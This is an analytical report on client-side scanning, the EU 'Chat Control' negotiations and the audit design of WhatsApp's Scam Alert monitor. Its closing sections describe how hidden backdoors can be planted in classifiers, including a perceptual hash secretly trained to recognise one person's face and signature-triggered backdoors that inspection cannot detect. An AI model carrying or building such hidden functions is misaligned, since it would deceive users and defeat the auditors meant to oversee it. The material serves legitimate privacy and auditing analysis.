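1. **Private search:** Scanning everyone's device searches private content without a warrant or any suspicion. In their view this amounts to bulk wiretapping, even though each phone does its own part of the work.
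2. **Changeable targets:** Only policy keeps the scan to abuse images. A new list or a software update could make it look for political photos or text.
3. **Pressure:** Governments will demand wider scanning, and companies often give in. Apple, for example, had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres under the control of a state-owned company.
4. **Secrecy:** The law forbids publishing abuse images, so the public can't check what the scan looks for.
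5. **Weak results:** Offenders can disguise their images, and attackers can create false matches. Both become easier when the software is on a phone that they can take apart.
6. **New security holes:** Extra software brings extra bugs. China's Green Dam filter, which the government required on new PCs from 2009, let any website its user visited take over the computer.

They conclude that nobody can deploy such scanning safely, and that the law should prohibit it wherever it prohibits bulk interception. Apple's rule that each hash must come from sources under two different governments didn't reassure them, because allied states such as Russia and Belarus could submit the same hashes.

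The premises about targets and pressure are the most important. If a company could reliably keep the list limited to abuse images, the remaining problems would be ordinary engineering risks to weigh against the benefit to children. The argument is weaker as a prediction, because pressure doesn't always succeed and Apple itself withdrew its scanning plan.

### The reply of Levy and Robinson

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote that their paper was not government policy. They start their case with what would be lost under end-to-end encryption. In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and passed 20,038 of them to local police forces, where they started or supported investigations. That year police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child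 abuse offences and safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson admit that it is impossible to tell from the data how many of these outcomes resulted from the reports.

They answer three objections:

- **False matches:** Several people check each flag before police act, so a constructed match wouldn't put an innocent person under investigation. An offender who is grooming a child also gains nothing by sending a harmless picture that the system mistakes for abuse.
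- **Hidden targets:** Child-protection charities could agree on a common list and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The scanner would refuse to work with any other list, and independent auditors could check that the list contained only abuse images.
- **Evasion:** Two offenders can both install software that doesn't scan. A child who is talking to a groomer almost certainly has the ordinary app, so scanning on the child's phone still works.

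The point about evasion is the strongest, and it applies to scam monitors too, because a victim has no reason to disable the protection. The proposal for the list also improves on secrecy, though Apple had already planned to publish a fingerprint of its list and allow audits. It protects less well against open political pressure. If a parliament passed a law adding terrorist images to the list, the auditors would correctly certify the longer list.

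Levy and Robinson also suggest a milder design in which a language model on the phone looks for signs of grooming and warns only the potential victim. Nothing leaves the phone unless the victim reports the conversation to the service's moderators. Apple's nudity warnings now work in nearly the same way.

### What silence tells the authorities

In *When PETs misbehave*, Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023) object to client-side scanning even if the list of images it looks for never grows. They use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. Under this theory, privacy requires more than keeping facts secret.

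According to the paper, scanning breaks those norms in two ways. First, when the scanner reports nothing, the authorities can infer that it found nothing, so they gain information about everybody. Second, police in liberal societies normally need a warrant to tap someone's communications, but a scanner searches them without any prior evidence.

The authorities do learn something about a person when the system doesn't report them, but very little, because almost nobody has such images. The argument about warrants is stronger for private messages than for Apple's plan, which covered only photos being uploaded to Apple's servers. Many companies already search such uploads without a warrant, so it is debatable which norm Apple would have broken.

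Balsa and Shvartzshnaider accept that breaking a norm is only a first sign of a violation, because the theory favours existing customs and some customs deserve to change. The next step is to weigh everyone's interests and ask whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting. Protecting children is plausibly one of those purposes, so the analysis doesn't settle the question, though it does shift the burden of proof to those who want to scan.

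### Hiding a second purpose in the hash

Checking the list of images might not be enough, because the hashing model itself can contain a hidden function. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained one model to recognise copies of images, its official purpose, and also the face of one chosen person. The model couldn't detect or recognise faces in general, so somebody who tested it on other people's faces would have found nothing unusual.

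Whoever supplied the model could switch on the face recognition by adding a single picture to the database, and that picture could look like illegal material. This weakens Levy and Robinson's proposal, because auditors could check that every image in the database appears illegal and still approve a system that searched for a dissident. They would also need to examine how the model was trained. Jain and colleagues warn that such a system could turn billions of devices into tools for locating people.

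The experiment shows that this is possible, but it is not evidence that Apple or anyone else has done it. Whoever plants the function also needs to receive the results. Under Apple's plan, no one would have learned of a match until the account passed the threshold, and the second hash and the reviewers would then have rejected a picture of a face. Those safeguards would have hindered an outsider far more than they would have hindered Apple itself or a government able to give Apple secret orders.

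In a monitor that only warns its user, a hidden function would either produce a strange warning that revealed it or produce no warning at all. Without a warning, the function would be useless to its author unless its result left the phone. Traffic tests like those described for ixi-O might detect the result being sent, though they can miss something as small as a flag. Harmful functions hidden in other kinds of model, known as backdoors, raise similar problems for anyone auditing a message monitor.

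### Which premises apply to a warning

Abelson and colleagues' premises don't all apply equally to a monitor that tells only its user.

| Premise | Does it apply when only the user learns of a flag? |
|---|---|
| **Private search** | Partly: software analyses private content, but no authority learns the result or can draw conclusions from silence |
| **Changeable targets** | Fully |
| **Pressure** | Partly: a government would also have to demand a way of reporting |
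| **Secrecy** | Less: developers can legally publish examples of scams, and users see what triggers a warning |
| **Weak results** | Partly: scammers can disguise their messages, but a false flag can't start a police investigation |
| **New security holes** | Fully, because the software processes content from strangers |

The conclusion about bulk surveillance therefore doesn't follow for a monitor of this kind. The same distinction was at the centre of the 2024 dispute over Google's call monitor. An update could still add a recipient, and this risk is higher where part of the route for sending material already exists. Apple's phones can detect nudity and, if the child chooses, send the material to the company for review. A fairly small software change would make that report automatic.

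Levy and Robinson would allow such a change in some cases. Their paper generally leaves the decision to report with the user, but suggests that a phone might sometimes alert moderators without the user's consent, for example when it detects with high confidence that a child is in imminent danger. Many people would accept that exception, but the user would no longer control who learns of a flag, and the outcome would depend on how often high-confidence detections are wrong.

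## The European proposal on child abuse material in private messages

Eight months after Apple postponed its photo scanning, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a regulation that could have made such scanning compulsory. Under the proposal of 11 May 2022, authorities could order messaging and hosting companies to search their users' content for child sexual abuse, even in end-to-end encrypted chats. Opponents call it "Chat Control". By December 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, but they still disagreed about who may search other content and what they may search for.

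### What the detection orders would have covered

The Commission's plan had four stages:

1. A company assesses the risk that people will use its service for child abuse, and takes steps to reduce it.
2. If a significant risk remains, a national authority can ask a court or an independent body for a detection order.
3. The company searches the service for up to 24 months, or up to 12 months for grooming.
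4. It sends what it finds to a new EU centre, which removes obvious mistakes and passes the rest to the police.

An order could cover known images, new images and grooming. **Known images" are pictures that a child-protection body has already verified, so software can match their hashes against a list, as in Apple's plan. **New images** are not on any list, so a classifier has to estimate whether the person is a child and whether the picture shows abuse, and it may not reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Detecting **grooming** requires even more judgement, because "don't tell your mum" may come from an abuser or from an aunt planning a birthday party. Software typically scores a conversation on several characteristics and combines the scores into a probability.

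To search encrypted messages, a company would have had to scan them on the phone. It would also have had to report people to the authorities, whereas a scam monitor warns its user.

### The temporary rule

Companies already scan many unencrypted messages voluntarily. Since December 2020 the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law on confidential communications, has applied to webmail and messaging apps, so this scanning needs an exemption. The EU passed a temporary one in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026.

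The next extension nearly failed. On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament backed it with limits, by 458 votes to 103, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission’s proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*. National governments wanted no changes, and their talks with Parliament collapsed five days later, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Parliament then rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to osna.fm's *EU Parliament Rejects Extension of "Chat Control" for Online Child Abuse*, and the exemption lapsed.

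Meister (2026) reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that some large companies kept scanning anyway, in his view illegally. The gap is therefore not evidence of what happens to investigations when scanning stops.

In July the governments sent Parliament a new text. *The Chat Control 1.0 saga*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, describes how the conservative EPP group used an urgent procedure to bypass the responsible committee and hold the vote just before the summer break. *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*, by Patrick Breyer, a former member of Parliament and one of the law's best-known opponents, reports that members voted 314 to 276 against the regulation. But rejecting a text at this stage takes 361 votes, a majority of all members, and more than 100 were absent. The regulation therefore passed and runs until 3 April 2028. By then a temporary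 measure from 2021 will have lasted almost seven years, apart from the gap.

The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), permits scanning without requiring it. Several of its conditions matter for on-device monitors:

- **Purpose:** Companies may use the exemption only to find, report and remove child sexual abuse. It gives a scam monitor no legal cover.
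- **Encryption and audio:** The exemption excludes audio, and any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The last words seem to rule out scanning a message on the phone just before encryption.
- **Human review:** A person must confirm a new image or a suspicion of grooming before the company reports it. Matches with known images don't need this check.
- **Text analysis:** Software may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to "deduce the substance" of a conversation. That condition suits a simple classifier better than a language model, which works by processing what people mean.
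- **Published errors:** Companies must report their false positives every year. Google, KT and LG Uplus publish no such figure for their scam monitors.

### What the companies' figures show

The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects the results of the five companies that reported under the earlier exemption. Three of them gave error figures based on a meaningful number of cases.

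| Company | Errors in 2023 | Errors in 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google, known images** | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flags that human reviewers didn't confirm |
| **Meta** | 0.32% | 0.12% | Removals and account actions reversed after an appeal |
| **Yubo, new images and grooming** | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action |

Meta's figure is the least informative because it counts only mistakes that users appealed, and users appealed only about 5% of Meta's decisions in 2024. Google's and Yubo's figures are easier to compare. About one flag in 185 was wrong when Google matched images against a list, compared with about one in eight when Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, judged new material. Human reviewers caught these errors, but they had to look at private content to do so.

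All these percentages describe flags, so none is a false positive rate, but the Commission confuses the two measures when it writes that a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". As with scam calls, this doesn't hold when the material is rare. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse, or fewer than three per million. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of that many items would raise 9.6 million false alarms a year. Even if it found all 26,000 real cases, only about one flag in 370 would be right. To reach 99% precision, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless item in 37 million.

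Matching known images comes much closer to that standard. The Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching tool, makes at most one false match in 50 billion. At that rate, Microsoft would see a false match about every five years. Google's human reviewers rejected a larger share of matches, perhaps because some images on the lists weren't clearly illegal. Even so, the case for searching for known images is much stronger on these figures than the case for searching for new images or grooming.

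### How many reports help the police

National governments didn't tell the Commission how many reports the police could act on. Denmark, which came closest, received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, about one for every five reports. The rest weren't necessarily false alarms. Sweden pointed out that several reports can concern the same user, and that some describe nothing illegal under Swedish law.

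The number of children identified is even harder to interpret, because most countries don't separate children found through company reports from those found in other ways. Austria, which counted only children found through reports from the US clearinghouse NCMEC, identified six in 2024 from 18,276 reports. Finland counted 1,045 and Italy 500. The Commission also couldn't link convictions to reports.

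It concluded that the data were "insufficient" to decide whether the scanning was proportionate, but found no indication that it was disproportionate. Breyer objected in *Chat control evaluation report* that this is no basis for a permanent law. He is right that those who want to search everyone's messages should have to show that it works. But the data are missing largely because governments and companies kept poor records, so their absence doesn't show that scanning fails.

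Child-protection groups worry more about abuse that goes undetected. Reports to NCMEC about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes part of the global decline to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse material. There is no reason to think that abuse itself fell by two-thirds. Over the same period, reports of grooming in the EU rose from 7,691 to 106,069, so companies were finding more of one kind of abuse while finding less of another.

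### Where the negotiators stand

Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, have been negotiating the permanent regulation since late 2025. The main dispute now goes beyond whether scanning should be compulsory.

| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can a company be forced to scan?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Whose messages?** | Everyone's on the service | Those of specific suspects | Everyone's, if the company chooses |
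| **What for?** | Known images, new images and grooming | Known images | Disputed among governments |
| **Who approves the search?** | A court or independent body | A judge | No one outside the company |
| **Encrypted messages?** | Included | Excluded | Excluded |

Parliament would therefore accept mandatory searches of a small number of people, while the Council would make searches voluntary for companies but allow them to search everyone. The Council's version is more intrusive for users who have done nothing suspicious.

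A German diplomatic cable of 18 November shows that the governments are divided. According to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine want to let companies search for all three targets, several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches only for known images. France and Hungary insist on including grooming. Meister reported in June that Italy, Poland and Austria were critical of any scanning by companies.

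Governments also doubt that Parliament's targeted orders would be useful, because the police can already obtain a suspect's data in other ways. This objection is serious because targeted searches can add to the evidence against someone the police already suspect, while voluntary scanning can reveal an offender nobody suspected. However, voluntary scanning does this by searching everyone else's messages too.

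Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argues that the courts would strike down any law that allows mass surveillance (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Meister reports that the Council's own lawyers also consider searching private communications without suspicion unlawful, and that they rejected a compromise in the spring because it still involved a general search. The temporary rule avoids part of this problem because, according to its preamble, "general and indiscriminate monitoring" interferes with confidentiality when it is permanent. The governments now want a permanent rule.

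The EU's data-protection authorities warned in 2022 that the original proposal could lead to indiscriminate scanning of almost all communications, and that tools for detecting new images and grooming made too many errors. The messaging service Signal has said it would leave the EU rather than build in a scanner. In late November or early December 2026, nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The current text provisionally excludes encrypted content, so the technical objections to scanning on the phone apply less to it than to the 2022 text, but the objections about errors and general monitoring still apply.

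On the other side, Europol's director was gravely concerned in March about losing the reports (Agence Europe, *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, told the Irish government, which chairs the Council until the end of December, that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The Children's Rights Alliance, an Irish group, also wants permanent rules, but ones that balance protection with privacy (Murphy, 2026, *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules*).

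The sixth round of talks ended on 29 September without agreement on private chats, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. Ireland has since considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of its political groups, though it denies contacting them. The governments' ambassadors had a new negotiating mandate on their agenda for 2 December, and the next round is on 8 December. If that round fails, the temporary rule still applies until 2028.

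### Laws that reward scanning

A law can also push companies towards scanning without ordering it. When the Council agreed its position in November 2025, critics argued that it would reward or penalise services according to whether they scanned "voluntarily". *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Ken Macon, who thought this would turn scanning into a business expectation. The worry is reasonable, since a company that must reduce the risk of abuse and may legally scan for it will struggle to explain to a regulator why it didn't. Encrypted messages would fall outside the scanning rules, but a regulator might treat the encryption itself as a risk.

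Tsai also wondered whether Apple's nudity warnings would be enough to comply. A reader replied that the warnings protect children from receiving or sending nudity, whereas the EU law is meant to catch adults who share abuse images. If regulators agreed, a company whose monitor warns only the user would still face pressure to add reporting.

In December 2025 the British government said it wanted to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images on their phones. Software would have to check pictures on the device, including those from encrypted chats, but would not need to read text or report anyone. At that stage the government was asking companies to cooperate, not compelling them. The block would need a way to identify which users are children, so adults might have to prove their age to turn it off. Separately, the Online Safety Act of 2023 allows the regulator, Ofcom,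 to order services to look for child abuse material in private messages. When the act passed, ministers said Ofcom would use this power on encrypted services only once that was technically feasible.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, a 2025 law, provides for banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of tens of millions of dollars for serious failures. It doesn't order anyone to read private messages, but a messaging company that can't read its users' chats could cite an on-device monitor as a reasonable step. The framework also requires companies to share intelligence about suspected scams with the authorities. A company might therefore have to pass on a flag that reaches its servers, but it arguably has nothing to share if the flag never leaves the phone.

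Under a deal on EU payment rules that negotiators reached in November 2025, banks must generally refund customers who pay a fraudster posing as their bank. Online platforms may have to compensate the bank if they leave fraudulent content up after someone reports it to them. Neither duty requires reading private messages, but a bank that must refund scam victims has a strong reason to want a warning during the call. In South Korea, K Bank already gets such warnings from KT's monitor, without a law of this kind.

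The Australian and European rules make message monitoring attractive to companies by penalizing missed scams, but they impose no comparable penalty for false alarms. A company that fears a fine for missing a scam, but not for frightening an honest caller's customer, has a reason to lower its threshold for flagging. Legislators could correct this by requiring companies to publish false positive rates, as the EU's temporary rule does for child abuse detection.

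### The steps of function creep

A monitor that warns its user about scams or nudity would have to change in one or more of four ways to become a surveillance tool. The cases so far include examples of three of these changes.

| Step | What has happened | What has not been observed |
|---|---|---|
| **New category** | Apple added gore and violence to its nudity warnings; Google added fake jobs and romance scams | A monitor that looks for political speech |
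| **New recipient** | KT's monitor alerts a bank; children can send flagged nudity to Apple | A phone monitor that reports its own user to the police |
| **New default** | Apple turned on its warnings for everyone under 18; Samsung's call monitor is on by default | A default that adults can't turn off |
| **Legal duty** | The Commission proposed one in 2022, and UK law allows one for abuse material | An order that makes a company scan encrypted messages on phones |

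Companies took the first three steps without a law forcing them to, usually for good reasons. These steps also left people some control, since the bank alerts and the reports to Apple still depend on the user's choice.

The EU proposal shows that the steps can happen out of order and can fail. The Commission proposed a legal duty first, before most phones had a monitor it could apply to, and both Parliament and the governments refused to extend it to encrypted messages. Since then, phone makers have installed much of the software such a duty would need. A future legislature could require less visible changes, such as removing the off switch from an existing monitor or making an optional report automatic.

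## WhatsApp's Scam Alert and what its audit measures can show

A company could make changes like these in an ordinary update that no outsider inspects. In August 2026 Meta published the design of Scam Alert, a scam monitor for its messaging app WhatsApp. The design includes several measures meant to let outsiders notice such changes. Google, KT, LG Uplus and GovTech have disclosed much less about how anyone could check their monitors.

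Scam Alert is off by default. Once the user turns it on, a model on the phone analyses messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts. Meta trained the model on chats that users had reported. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* (2026), a flagged chat displays the words "This may be a scam", which the sender can't see. The user can block or report the sender, continue the chat, or mark it as trusted. Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp is testing a new warning for scam messages* (2026) explains that marking a chat as trusted stops Scam Alert from flagging it again. In late August only a few Android beta testers had the feature, and Meta doesn't appear to have released it more widely since.

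### Sending everyone the same model

WhatsApp downloads the model separately from the app, so Meta can respond to new scams without waiting for people to update. Without safeguards, this would also let Meta, or a government with power over it, send one person a different model, such as one that put scam warnings on messages from a particular lawyer. The design has six steps, each of which blocks a different attack:

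1. **List the files.** Meta's server computes a hash of every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest. Unlike Apple's perceptual hashes, these change completely if a single bit of the file changes. Anyone who tampers with a file on the download servers therefore creates a mismatch.
2. **Get a signature.** Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs a hash of the manifest with a key that Meta doesn't hold. An engineer at Meta can't forge this approval.
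3. **Record the model.** The signed hash goes into a transparency ledger, a public log to which entries can be added but not changed or removed. This happens before any phone receives the model. Meta could still record a model meant for one person, but anyone could see the extra entry and ask what it was for.
4. **Download anonymously.** The phone sends its request through a relay run by another company. The relay knows the phone's internet address but can't read the request, while Meta's server can read the request but doesn't get the address. The server therefore can't tell when its intended target is asking.
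5. **Check on the phone.** The app verifies the signature, looks for the manifest in the ledger and compares every file with its hash. It also checks that the ledger entry is recent, so that an attacker can't send an old model with a known weakness. If any check fails, the app refuses to load the model.
6. **Choose test groups at random.** Meta tries out new models on some users first. Each phone assigns itself to a group with a random number it generates, and the app rejects groups below a minimum size or groups that Meta has shrunk. Meta therefore can't disguise an attack on one person as a test.

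Small mistakes can defeat a design like this. Meta uses similar methods in Private Processing, which runs WhatsApp features such as message summaries on servers inside trusted execution environments. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine that system, and *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 problems. Meta fully resolved 16 of them, including six of the eight most serious.

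A phone uses an anonymous credential to prove that it runs the real WhatsApp. The reviewers found that the server could have given each phone a different key for this credential, then recognised the phone by that key when it returned. They also found that phones didn't check which of Cloudflare's logs a ledger entry came from, so an engineer could have recorded a malicious program in a test log that nobody was watching. Meta fixed both problems. The reviewers had the full source code, and someone who had read only a description of the design would probably have missed them.

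Hess and colleagues also found that the ledger depended on Cloudflare's honesty. Its entries weren't mathematically linked, so Cloudflare could have shown a researcher one entry and later shown somebody else a different one for the same position. The two would have discovered this only by comparing that entry. The usual remedy is to include a hash of all earlier entries in each new one. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash, so two people who agree on the latest hash can be confident they have the same history.

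Meta replied that future versions would rely less on trusting a third party. It updated its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in October 2026, but the paper still calls the record "a simple log maintained by a third party". Cloudflare keeps the logs for both Private Processing and Scam Alert, but Meta hasn't made clear whether they are the same kind. Cloudflare already audited WhatsApp's public encryption keys, as Meunier and Galicer describe in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. For Scam Alert, a user can export a report from the app and look up the matching entry on Cloudflare's site. If enough people did this and compared results, Cloudflare would risk being caught if it showed different histories to different people.

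All six steps also rely on the WhatsApp app, which Meta writes. An update to the app could weaken the checks without changing the model or the ledger. Researchers can reverse-engineer the app to see whether the checks are still there, but they would have to do so for every version. Hess and colleagues' review left out the related threat of an attacker breaking into the distribution system and giving different people different versions of WhatsApp.

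### Counting warnings without learning who got them

Meta wants to know how often the model warns people and what they do next. The phone counts the warnings and the user's responses. At a random time when the phone is idle, it sends the counts through a relay to a trusted execution environment. Before sending them, the phone uses attestation to check which program is running there and compares that program with a public ledger. The program adds the counts to those from other phones and discards the individual counts. It suppresses any total with too few contributors, adds random noise to the rest, and then releases them to Meta. The method builds on a system for collecting statistics from phones that Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack*.

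This is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise that "even the fact a scam was detected" reaches its servers only if the user reports it, because a count of one warning records that fact. The count reaches a computer in Meta's system in encrypted form, and Meta can't read it if the protections work. The promise therefore holds only if "our servers" excludes the protected ones. It would be more accurate to promise that Meta can't find out which users received warnings.

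The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published total can reveal about one person. Suppose that 1,000 people other than Ana received a warning yesterday, and someone who knows this wants to find out whether she did too. He could tell from the exact total, which would be 1,000 if she didn't and 1,001 if she did. If the system adds a random positive or negative number and publishes 1,003, he can't be sure, because either total could have produced that result.

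How unsure the observer remains depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Including Ana's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor between 1/e^ε and e^ε. For ε = 0.5, the upper limit is about 1.65. If the observer first thought there was a 50% chance that Ana had received a warning, the published total could raise that to at most 62%, because 1.65 ÷ (1.65 + 1) is 0.62. The table shows other values for Laplace noise, a common method, when each person can add at most one to the total.

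| ε | Average size of the noise | Highest probability the observer can reach from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 10 | 52% |
| **0.5** | 2 | 62% |
| **5** | 0.2 | 99% |

An average error of 2 hardly matters in a total of 1,000, so good privacy reduces accuracy only slightly when many people contribute. At ε = 5, though, such a well-informed observer could become almost certain. Meta's announcement doesn't give its values of ε or δ (a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails), but Meta plans to show both to users in the app. Built-in limits also stop the app from sending counts if the settings would give too little privacy.

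Each additional release weakens the privacy guarantee. If Ana could appear in 30 daily totals, each with ε = 0.5, the simplest calculation gives a combined ε of 15, which guarantees almost no privacy. Meta therefore limits both the number of releases and their combined ε.

Because the noise is added only inside the trusted execution environment, privacy before that point depends on the hardware. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes a similar system whose guarantees are "subject to the correctness of" the processors. Hess and colleagues cite cheap attacks that extracted secret keys from older AMD chips, though the attacker needed physical access. Meta has promised to publish the program that handles Scam Alert's counts, along with the source code of the parts that affect privacy. It should also let outsiders rebuild the program from that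 code so they can confirm that the two match. They couldn't do this for Private Processing at the time of the review, and Google's Private AI Compute has the same problem.

A break-in would still do limited damage, because the attacker would get small numbers from phones that the system tries not to identify. Those numbers are far less revealing than the call summaries LG Uplus exposed.

### What the counts leave out

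Meta plans to use people's responses to judge whether warnings are accurate. If someone marks a flagged chat as trusted, that suggests a false positive. But a person who has fallen for a scam will also mark the chat as trusted. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, points out that users make this decision under pressure, when a skilled scammer may already have gained their trust.

The table shows two invented monitors that would send Meta the same counts.

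| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| **Warnings** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Warnings about real scams** | 900 | 700 |
| **Scam victims who mark the chat as trusted** | 100 | 0 |
| **Users who correctly mark a harmless chat as trusted** | 50 | 150 |
| **Total chats marked as trusted** | 150 | 150 |

A's precision is 90% and B's is 70%, but each produces 1,000 warnings and 150 trusted chats. In A, a hundred users are in serious trouble, but their actions look like corrections. If Meta responded by making the model flag less readily, it could protect people like them even less.

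Meta describes these counts as essential for measuring the false positive rate, but the rate can't be calculated from them because the phone doesn't report how many conversations it checked. At best, the counts give Meta a rough idea of precision. They can also reveal sudden changes, such as warnings doubling overnight after a model update, which would probably mean something has gone wrong.

Scams that the model misses aren't counted. Meta could estimate how often this happens from the scams that users report. It receives the messages in those reports, so it could run the current model on them and publish the share that the model flags. The estimate would leave out victims who never realise they were deceived, and Meta would have to use reports that it hadn't used for training.

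The totals can also hide errors that affect only a few people. Suppose 60 testers chat mainly in Welsh, and the model flags their harmless conversations ten times as often as everyone else's. Their results would barely change the overall rate. If Meta counted Welsh speakers separately with a minimum group size of 100, the system would suppress the result. The minimum protects their privacy, but someone would then have to look for the problem in another way.

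People who trust a flagged chat can choose to send Meta the last five messages they received in it. This gives Meta real examples of false alarms, which Google's call monitor doesn't collect. Some of the examples will come from deceived users, though, and scammers could submit their own messages from a second account. If Meta accepted every example as harmless, it would teach the model to ignore successful scams. Meta's staff should therefore check the examples before using them for training. The person who sent the five messages also hasn't agreed to share them.

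### Who has the weights

Even a perfect ledger shows only that a model has changed. Each entry contains a hash, which doesn't show what the new model flags or how often it is wrong. The ledger also protects people much less against a public change for everyone than against a secret change for one user. If Meta openly announced that Scam Alert now also looks for extremist content, Meta would record the new model, Cloudflare would sign it, and every phone with the feature on would accept it.

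Outsiders need the model's weights to find out what it does. Meta's announcement contains two accounts of who can get them. In one passage, Meta says it publishes the weights so that independent researchers can check the model's purpose. In another, it says it gives them to experienced researchers in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws. Notebookcheck repeated the first account.

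The narrower account fits the evidence better. Selected researchers have had access, but there doesn't appear to be a public download. In late November 2026, Meta was inviting researchers on its bug bounty site to test Private Processing, but the site didn't mention Scam Alert. A beta tester with the right skills could probably copy the model without an invitation, because the phone has to store the weights to use them and Meta says its download servers deliver only "publicly published files". A developer extracted Apple's NeuralHash from an iPhone's software in much the same way.

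By early December, no outside researcher appeared to have published findings about Scam Alert. Meta says it gave some researchers an early version of the app to confirm that no message content left the phone, and gave others the weights to confirm that the model looked only for scams. It hasn't said how many took part or what they concluded. Reviews of Private Processing can't substitute for these findings, because it is a different product with different models. NCC Group (2025), another security firm, spent 115 person-days reviewing that system, including the proofs that a program is in the log. Meta also records Private Processing's models in the log while keeping them private, so recording a model doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has examined it.

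Bug bounties are useful for finding security holes. Meta's *WhatsApp Private Processing* lists the log and the attestation among the parts of that system researchers can test, with rewards of up to $300,000. But Meta's bounty rules, in a version from before Scam Alert, exclude software bugs that create no security or privacy risk, and a model that keeps flagging honest landlords might count as such a bug. Meta plans to extend the programme to findings that the model does something other than detect scams, or that scammers can systematically evade it. Meta should also include error rates, and let researchers publish them even if they find nothing that earns a reward. Otherwise, a lack of published problems could mean that the model works well, that nobody tested it, or that nobody was paid to write up the results.

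Users can do some checking themselves using the app's log of Scam Alert's activity. Meta describes the log once as listing the messages the model scanned and once as listing those it flagged. Only a log of every scanned message would let a victim tell whether the model missed the scam or never checked it. Such a log would also reveal more to a controlling partner who can unlock the phone, as with Pango's history.

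The log also records which version of the model made each decision. If that version's weights were public, the victim could give the message to a researcher, who could run it through the same model and confirm the mistake. An honest sender could do the same after a false alarm. Neither check is possible with Google's call monitor, which keeps no record of the conversation and whose model weights aren't public.

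### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Publishing the model's weights would not let researchers rule out a hidden function. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a secret way to change its answers, that no practical test will reveal.

The first backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The trainer adds a small check to an ordinary model. If one part of the input is a valid signature for another part, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who submits millions of ordinary inputs will get ordinary answers, because triggering the backdoor would require forging a signature. This works with any classifier, but someone with the weights might notice the extra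 check.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights. It applies to a simpler kind of model, whose first layer consists of random numbers that the trainer draws before training the rest. A dishonest trainer draws them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the model's answer by slightly altering the input. Even someone who also has the training data could not tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

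Scam Alert's model is almost certainly not of this second kind, and Goldwasser and colleagues didn't prove that every type of model can hide a backdoor from full inspection. But their result rules out a general method for certifying that any given model is free of backdoors. Researchers who examine Scam Alert's weights can find evidence of a second purpose. If they find none, they can say only that they didn't see the things they tested for. That is weaker than Meta's claim that researchers can verify the model is "purpose built for scams and nothing else".

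These backdoors respond only to a message that somebody has prepared with the secret, so they are poorly suited to spying on people who write normally. But a corrupt employee could use one to sell scammers a way to avoid warnings. A model that responded to a particular name or slogan would be more worrying politically, and would resemble the hidden face recognition that Jain and colleagues built into an image-matching model. Testers could discover that kind of function only if they thought to try the right name or slogan.

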